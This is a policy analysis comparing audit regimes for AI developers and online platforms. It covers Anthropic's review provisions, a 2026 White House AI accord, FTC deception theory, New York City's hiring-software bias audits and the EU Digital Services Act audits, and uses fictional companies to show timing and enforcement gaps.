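The policy provides for outside review of the Risk Reports and, separately, of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The review of a Risk Report assesses its adequacy. The reviewer judges the reasoning, states disagreements, recommends ways to reduce risk and comments on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic may redact the reviewer's copy only where it needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish criticism of the company. This review is considerably more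 thorough than the Illinois compliance audit.

Anthropic also sets stricter conditions on who may conduct the reviews. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and family members of Anthropic's staff may not take part. The policy advises against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, a dependence that the Illinois act doesn't mention.

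Anthropic seldom has to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report. It must do so when the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly in large part because AI does the research. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from judging the company's conclusions, and the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can decide that they do. Until Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable, it can publish Risk Reports without an outside reviewer, unless the trust asks for one.

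The timing limits what a review can prevent. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer approve the report and any related release plans, then send the report to the board and the trust. The reviewer receives it within a week of that and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, by which time the company may already have released the model. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but it hasn't yet committed to this. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

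The procedural review closely resembles the Illinois audit. Anthropic says it will "commission" a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This covers only when the company orders the review, just as the Illinois duty covers when it retains the auditor. Anthropic does not set a completion date or commit to publishing the result, so this interval, unlike the one for Risk Reports, is hard for outsiders to check. The similar wording suggests that a company can call an audit yearly without deciding when anyone will be able to read the results, but it is not evidence that Anthropic intends to delay.

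Employees may provide a better check. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them and to accept anonymous reports of noncompliance. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop staff from raising safety concerns. An employee who knows that a review is late or shallow can complain, but under the policy the complaint goes to the company's own officers and directors.

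### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

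The accord describes four layers of control, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company corrects the problems reported.

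If Tarn signed the accord, it could choose and pay Pell as its auditor. National Law Review notes that the accord has no rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also creates no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common testing method and have only agreed to meet to develop standards.

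An external assessor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If Tarn intended its monitoring software to scan one conversation in a thousand, and it did, Pell could report that the control worked. The accord also doesn't specify how often assessments must take place. A single assessment would arguably satisfy it, so the accord by itself doesn't establish a periodic audit.

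The accord goes beyond the Illinois act by making a board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems an auditor finds. National Law Review says this is valuable because a company may have a large financial incentive to release a model despite unresolved risks, and independent directors can weigh that incentive against the auditor's findings. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do after a serious finding.

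### The deadlines that came later

The government began to organize the work within days. On October 4, *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

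The companies agreed to their first deadlines on December 3, 65 days after the signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, citing a White House statement, that they agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

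These dates improve on the original text, and because they came out of a meeting between the companies and the government, a single company would find it awkward to change them alone. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding, so the administration had added a timetable but no penalty for missing it.

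The timetable also sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit. Tarn could sign a contract with Pell on December 31, meet the deadline, and receive its first report on whatever date the two had agreed. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so Pell might spend January with no agreed standard to test against, and Tarn could reasonably tell it to wait. Hiring auditors early would help if they advised on the standards, but an auditor that helps write a standard has less reason to criticize it later.

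The deadlines are a useful test of formal compliance, because whether a company has an auditor by the end of December is a yes-or-no question. But even if all six companies meet them, that will show little about whether they would allow a thorough audit, since hiring an auditor is cheap and exposes no faults.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

The accord's lack of a penalty might matter less if companies could be penalized under another law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against businesses that deceive consumers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, discusses the suggestion that the FTC could punish a company that publicly promised an audit but did not have one. In Cato's view, this would give the government enough power to punish bad actors while leaving companies free to choose auditors without government licensing.

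How well the theory works depends on what the company said. Suppose Tarn announces that Pell has examined its controls and found them sound, but Pell never finished the work. Tarn has made a false statement about a past event, and customers may have bought its services because of it. If Tarn merely fails to hire Pell by December 31, the case is weaker. Tarn can reply that it meant to keep its promise but couldn't find a suitable auditor, and failing to carry out a plan isn't obviously lying. It might add that the deadline appeared in a White House statement and that Tarn never advertised it to customers. The accord is harder to disown, because the signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed" to the controls and audits.

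Vague wording further weakens the case. Cato asks who would decide whether internal controls are "robust", and an agency alleging deception would need an answer. A company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting in January can miss the date without having said anything false. Anthropic raises a different problem by telling readers that it will keep updating its policy. If it announced a longer interval between Risk Reports before adopting it, the FTC would struggle to show that the company had misled anyone about the new schedule. The FTC would have a better case if the company missed the deadline under the old text and claimed to have met it.

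The FTC would also have to find out. National Law Review notes that because the accord doesn't require publication, the public may have to rely on what companies say about their own audits. The theory would work best where a company has made a specific claim and an employee or the auditor contradicts it. It probably wouldn't cover a shallow audit that the company truthfully described as an audit.

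Cato asks whether a favorable audit would protect a company from legal action, whether sanctions would be only financial, and whether the FTC would wait for a settlement before acting further. It worries that these open questions leave the executive branch too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. The FTC chairman leads the task force and will know which companies missed their dates, which makes enforcement more likely. But an official who negotiates with the companies may also be reluctant to sue them, or may choose which ones to sue for political reasons.

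A court could also use the accord after an accident. Cato suggests that the accord's practices might come to count as the industry standard, which courts could then apply even to companies that never signed. Judges would have to develop such a rule case by case, usually after someone had been harmed, so it would do little to make an audit happen on time.

Relying on deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The FTC can check whether a developer kept to the exact dates it published, but it has no promise to enforce if the developer published nothing or stayed out of the accord, as Microsoft did. The Illinois act only partly corrects this, because it requires every large developer to publish a framework but lets the developer decide how much to promise in it. Anthropic states in its policy that it will use separate documents where legal requirements go further than the policy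 or differ from it. A company could therefore put an ambitious voluntary schedule in one document and a modest legal commitment in another, and the Illinois auditor would have to check only the legal commitment.

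## New York City: yearly bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated employment decision tools, which are programs that score, rank or filter people applying for a job or a promotion. The city enacted the law in late 2021, postponed it twice while officials wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It therefore has a record of how companies and officials behave once an AI audit is compulsory, and Illinois won't have one for years.

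The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars employers from using a tool more than a year after its latest bias audit. If a fictional employer, Brill, ranks applicants with leased software whose latest audit is dated March 1, 2025, it can't use the software after March 1, 2026 without a new audit. Signing a contract with an auditor isn't enough, because the auditor must finish before Brill uses the tool. The Illinois act has no such cutoff, so on paper New York gives companies much less control over timing. Brill's permission ends automatically, without any official acting, but Brill could keep using the software in violation of the rule until somebody notices.

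Brill chooses the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the software, and must not work for Brill or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors, according to its guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Before using the tool, Brill must publish the audit's date and a summary of the results on its website, and keep them there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

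The fines are small but can accumulate. Gibson Dunn (2023) gives the department's range as $375 to $1,500 for each violation, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum as $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. As Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024), the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the maximum could be much higher. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a missed audit doesn't grow with the delay.

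### The impact ratio

A bias audit compares how often the software favors different groups. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and then compares it with the highest rate:

*impact ratio* = *selection rate of the group* ÷ *selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to Brill, and the software advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.84 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

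US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Brill's software passes it. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, and the department confirms that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. One of the department's own worked examples, for software that scores applicants on "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the software without breaching Local Law 144. The law relies on lawsuits, embarrassment and job seekers' choices to make employers respond to bad results.

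### How an employer decides that the law doesn't apply

The law covers software only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department's rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

Brill could escape the law by changing how much weight it gives the software's score. If the score counts for 40% of its decision, an interview for 35% and a written test for 25%, the score has the most weight and Brill needs an audit. If Brill cuts the score to 35% and raises the interview to 40%, it doesn't need one, provided the score never overrules the other evidence, even though the software and any bias in it are unchanged. Wright and colleagues note that outsiders, who can't see the weights, have no formal way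 to challenge an employer's decision that it falls outside the law. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition, according to the review of earlier research in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

There is a reasonable case for this discretion, but it prevents outsiders from measuring how many employers obey the law. Employers know best how they use their software, and one that relies less on a biased score has arguably done what the city wanted. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

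### What a missing audit proves

Published audits were scarce from the start. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding audit results from five companies in the first months. Wright and colleagues then searched systematically in October and November 2023. They trained 155 students to look for audits and candidate notices as a job seeker would, on employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the 391 employers had hired Cornell University graduates. The researchers verified what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

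Wright and colleagues found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The students probably missed some notices because they didn't submit applications and so couldn't see those that employers send by email. The counts were probably also lower because 124 of the employers had no New York job open at the time. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which probably raised the number of audits they found.

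Even for an employer with New York jobs, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Brill may not use such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the definition. It may have posted the audit on a page the students never reached. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of the law, because it is using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or because it is hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The public can't tell whether an employer is complying, because it can't tell whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. All 23 may be correct, but the researchers had no legal power to check.

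This problem is unlikely to recur on the same scale with frontier developers, because their disclosure statements will give Illinois officials a short list of companies whose audits to look for. Discretion in Illinois mostly affects the content of the audit, since developers choose what to promise in their frameworks and auditors decide which deviations are material.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

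Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. According to Wright and colleagues, however, auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reported that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

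Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a public website could help an applicant's lawyer or a federal investigator. In 2023 one company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If publishing its audit raised Brill's chance of a similar settlement by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $18,250. With a 1% chance of paying the $547,500 fine for a year without a published audit, Brill's expected fine would be only $5,475, so it would save money by hiding the result. The city could make publishing less expensive than hiding by raising the chance of the fine to 4%, for an expected fine of $21,900.

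Later evidence partly weakens the suspicion that companies publish only favorable audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some companies were evidently willing to publish low ratios, although an audit with many ratios can easily contain a low one, and the contents of the withheld audits are unknown.

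An AI developer could be similarly tempted to withhold a finished report, since an honest report in Illinois may expose it to larger fines than no report. But doing so would be riskier for a developer than for Brill, because officials will know which companies owe a report.

### What the auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that loose rules would let dishonest companies pick the most flattering data. The sample is small, and auditors could gain business from a stricter law, but their complaints fit what other researchers found in the published audits.

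Part of the difficulty is that the law places the duty on employers, most of whom lease the software from vendors. An auditor hired by an employer typically can't examine the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the software, and the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

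Auditors also often don't know every applicant's race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, and the department doesn't let auditors estimate it. Suppose another 60 people applied to Brill without stating their sex. If all 60 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 84 of 260 women, or 32%, and their impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.65. If all 60 were women and it advanced them, the ratio rises to 1.11, which means that it selected women at a higher rate than men. Both extremes are unlikely. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

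If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the department set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Such an audit can meet the yearly requirement without showing anything about how the software treats real applicants.

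The strict one-year limit didn't solve the timing problem either. Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The other 12 aren't necessarily violations, because some of those employers may have stopped using the software. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the reports they replaced. The department lets employers limit the data to a particular period and only expects the audit to explain why, so an employer might be able to satisfy the rule with a new audit of old data.

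AI developers build their own models and hold the logs, so they can't blame a vendor for missing evidence as Brill can. The problem of stale evidence is more likely to recur, because the Illinois act also doesn't specify which months an audit must cover.

### Waiting for complaints

The city's enforcement depends on complaints. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate proactively or demand evidence, and it gave job seekers no right to sue. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024. The department asks applicants to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant whom Brill rejected may not know that software was involved, let alone how Brill weighted the score.

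Applicants who tried to complain about hiring software might not have reached the department, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's telephone hotline, and that 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department.

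The department had also examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential issues. Some of these may not have been violations, and one company could have had several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller blamed poor procedure, because the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

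The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools. DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement to follow, and so did DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their predictions should be read with some caution because both firms sell services to employers who worry about enforcement, and DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

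WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring audits, officials could ask Brill for the weights behind its decisions rather than rely on an applicant to guess them. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that the mayor has also proposed letting individuals and nonprofits sue over unlawful business practices, though it is unclear whether this would cover a missing bias audit.

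It is too early to tell how much of this effort will go to hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. WilmerHale's main example of the department's new approach, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried the notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and listed no results.

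Illinois officials can tell that a report is missing without receiving a complaint, but they may need employees to tell them that one is shallow. They could also misjudge the reports they receive. New York's staff reviewed short summaries based on a simple ratio and still missed most of the potential issues that the Comptroller's auditors found. A redacted report on whether a developer followed its own safety framework will be much harder to check than those summaries.

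## The European Union: yearly platform audits and powers over AI models

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already requires yearly audits of Google, Meta and the group that owns xAI, though the audits cover their online platforms and not their AI models as such. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays a private auditor. But the EU also limits how long an audit may take, and the European Commission, its executive body, can demand evidence and impose large fines. Platforms have published three yearly rounds of audit reports since 2024. These reports show how well audits work when the company has less control over timing and an authority can compel it to comply.

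Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit "at their own expense and at least once a year", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The auditor checks whether the platform handles reports of illegal content properly, keeps a public archive of advertisements, and complies with the other duties in the same chapter of the act. One of those duties is to assess the "systemic risks" of the service each year, such as harm to children, and take measures to reduce them, which closely resembles the work behind a frontier AI framework.

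### Independence and access

The DSA's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept payment that depends on the result. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) bar consultants who helped design the platform's internal controls, but allow the firm that audits its financial accounts. A large platform can therefore still be a valuable client of its DSA auditor. An experiment in Gujarat tested how much such dependence on a client affects an auditor's reports.

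Auditors also have clearer rights to evidence than they do in Illinois. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises "without undue delay".

### Which dates the platform controls

The Commission expects a European platform to complete an audit at least once a year, and under its rules an audit is complete only when the report is finished. A platform therefore can't meet this duty just by signing a contract with an auditor, as Tarn, the fictional AI developer, could argue it did in Illinois when it signed with Pell. Each audit must also cover the period starting where the previous one stopped, so a platform can't leave out the month of a bad product launch.

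Suppose the Commission notifies a fictional platform, Fenn, on January 1, 2027 that it is large enough to need an audit. The audited period starts four months later, on May 1, and the auditor must complete the report within a year of that date. Fenn must publish the report within three months of receiving it, so the public would see it by about August 1, 2028. That is fifteen months after the audited period began, compared with almost two years on Tarn's schedule in Illinois.

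Within these limits, Fenn and the auditor agree when the audited period ends, when testing starts and finishes, and when the report is due. Fenn chooses the day of publication within the three months. But the report must include, as an annex, the contract that sets the audit's timetable, and must disclose any change to the contract during the audit, so readers can see afterwards whether the audit ran late.

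If the auditor finds fault, it recommends measures and a timeframe for them. Fenn has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" saying what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any alternative. Fenn may remove confidential passages from the versions it publishes, but the Commission, unlike Illinois officials, receives the complete reports.

Skipping the audit would breach the DSA. Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $3 billion fine has an expected cost of $3 million, which is what Tarn saved by skipping its audit.

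The Commission usually begins with a request for information and may then open an investigation. If it finds a likely breach, it issues preliminary findings, and the platform can reply before the final decision. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the Commission had sent 58 requests and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine.

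### What the audits reported

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. It must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaches one obligation gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaches half of them. The table combines KPMG's figures for the first two rounds.

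| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with an audit duty | 19 | 25 |
| Reports published by December | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Other overall result | 1 | 4 |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The count of 18 negative opinions comes from an earlier KPMG article. A chart in KPMG's later study puts the negative share for 2024 at 84%, or 16 of 19, perhaps because KPMG classified some reports differently. The four other results in 2025 were a fully positive opinion for the adult site Stripchat, a positive opinion with comments for Snapchat, and no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram.

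Nearly every company has filed an audit report. New York's bias-audit law produced far fewer reports, but the comparison is uneven because the European Commission names each platform that owes an audit, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and because the EU's possible fine is much larger. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributes, but together they seem to secure formal compliance.

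It is less clear how many reports were on time. The first-round reports were due by November 28, 2024, according to KPMG, and the second round appeared in late November and early December 2025, according to the Dutch journal Compact. The shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX had published nothing by December 2025, but they weren't necessarily late. The Commission designated Temu on May 31, 2024 and XNXX on July 10. If it notified each platform on the day it was designated, the first-audit rules would have allowed Temu to publish as late as the end of December 2025 and XNXX as late as February 2026. The third round was also incomplete when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on December 1, 2026.

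The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may partly reflect better compliance. KPMG reports clear improvements in transparency reporting and in how platforms explain their recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has some interest in showing that audits work. Its percentages for each year also exclude the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor stops giving conclusions on the obligations a platform is most likely to breach, the share of negative conclusions falls even though the platform hasn't changed.

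Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share of them in 2025, but in 2025 its auditor judged whole articles of the law. KPMG counted each judgment once for every obligation in the article, so one fault could count several times. X had no negative conclusions on single obligations in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

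Auditors had fairly limited complaints about access. EY reported that Facebook had "cooperated fully" and placed no limits on the audit. The auditor of Zalando, a clothing retailer, said it lacked sufficient evidence to reach some conclusions. Unclear standards were a more common difficulty. Deloitte reported in its review of the first round that platforms had interpreted the act's terms differently, and KPMG blamed "subjective interpretation" for some of the uncertainty about systemic risks.

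### Silence where the Commission was investigating

Many of the missing conclusions concerned obligations that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The gaps included the protection of children and the assessment of systemic risks. The practice was common by the third round, when KPMG again gave no conclusion on TikTok's protection of minors and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the retailer Shein.

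The auditors say they can't be confident enough to reach a conclusion when the Commission may hold confidential evidence they haven't seen. An association of accounting firms, the European Contact Group, advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if their opinion later conflicts with the Commission's.

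Holznagel answers that Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation, and that auditors are most useful where officials already suspect a breach. The auditors' reason supports withholding a positive conclusion better than a negative one, because unseen evidence could easily reveal a breach the auditor missed but is less likely to excuse one the auditor found in the platform's own records. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025. If the Illinois Attorney General sued Tarn, Pell could make the auditors' argument and withhold its conclusion on the promise that Tarn had allegedly broken.

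### X and its change of auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the association's advice. The Commission had opened its investigation of X in December 2023, but FTI still gave conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Albert found that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but failed to produce it.

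X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. The DSA lets a platform reject recommendations if it gives reasons, so the refusal wasn't in itself a breach, though any failure to manage the risks would be.

X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belonged to the European Contact Group. In the second round, BDO withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. Albert describes the switch as trying to hit "the reset button". X's motive is unproven, but it could easily have predicted what BDO would do because the group had published its advice. The DSA limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but it doesn't stop the platform from replacing an auditor after one critical report. Tarn could replace Pell just as easily in Illinois.

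Platforms that change auditors don't always get a more lenient one. Albert found that only two of the 19 platforms in the first two rounds switched auditors: X and the shopping platform AliExpress. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round and withheld its conclusions on systemic risk. FTI, its auditor by the third round, concluded that AliExpress had failed to show that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough. The Commission had already fined AliExpress €550 million over such products, so FTI could report the problem with little fear that the Commission would disagree.

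On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it restricted researchers' access to public data. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the decision, in which the Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each checkmark application. The Commission used X's internal documents and evidence from civil society groups to build its case, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026).

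The Commission was still investigating systemic risk when it fined X, so the fine did not settle whether FTI was right about it. The case does show that a well-informed authority can reach findings that an auditor won't. X's second-round audit contained no negative conclusion on any individual obligation, but the Commission fined X for three breaches at about the time the audit report came out.

### Findings on TikTok and Meta

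The Commission has also acted in several areas where the auditors of TikTok and Meta gave no conclusion. KPMG gave none on TikTok's advertising archive, among other areas, and the Commission said in May 2025 that the archive was in breach. TikTok avoided a fine in December by promising changes, TRT World reports. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of its addictive design. According to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*, a Hungarian news report, the Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. Nine months later, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported further action over TikTok's main feed.

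In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained "largely unchanged" through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also acted on Meta's tools for reporting illegal content, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). In the first round of audits, EY had withheld conclusions on parts of both subjects.

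These overlaps don't prove that the auditors would have missed the problems. The auditors withheld conclusions on subjects the Commission was investigating, so its later findings were likely to concern those same subjects. Meta can still contest the preliminary findings. But because the auditors reached no conclusion on these subjects, their audits gave the public no independent warning during investigations that lasted for years. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached the scam finding more than two and a half years later.

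### Who decides what the law requires

Even where auditors gave conclusions, they often used the platform's own definition of compliance. Holznagel found that EY's standards for auditing Facebook usually copied the legal text and added the company's definitions where they existed. Facebook defined a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the account in the country concerned for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY could therefore check whether Facebook met its 72-hour target without deciding whether 72 hours was quick enough.

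The Commission's rules are partly responsible. They require auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and allow a "positive with comments" conclusion when the platform meets those benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. Holznagel argues that this lets auditors use a platform's measurements but not its interpretation of the law. The wording supports relying on the platform's interpretation more than he allows, at least for obligations with vague terms such as "timely". His position is stronger for systemic risks, because the rules expressly require auditors to analyze whether safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they can't determine by checking whether the company followed its own procedures.

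Auditors still mostly checked procedures. Platforms must assess the risks of some new features before launching them, and Albert found that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do so. They could recommend this without deciding whether a particular feature should have been assessed. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the recommender system, because algorithms might not always work as intended. Holznagel considers that possibility a reason to test the system more closely.

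A lack of official guidance explains some of this caution, but auditors can set their own standards. FTI used readability tests to judge whether X's terms of service were clear, and it disclosed its benchmark, so readers could dispute the choice. The Commission similarly rejected X's argument that the act could not be enforced without more guidelines.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) compared all nineteen first-round audits and found large differences in how platforms carried out their duty to publish data about their own work. She notes that financial auditors have standards developed over decades, while platforms still use different formats and measures in their reports. An Illinois auditor will have even less to check a company's conduct against. A DSA auditor can at least compare Facebook's 72 hours with the word "timely" in the law, but Pell must rely mainly on Tarn's own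 promises.

The Commission could change its rules on audits. On December 4, 2026, it asked for evidence for a wider evaluation of the DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. Critics could use the evaluation to seek a rule on withheld conclusions, though the newspaper's summary of the topics doesn't mention audits.

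### Direct powers over AI models

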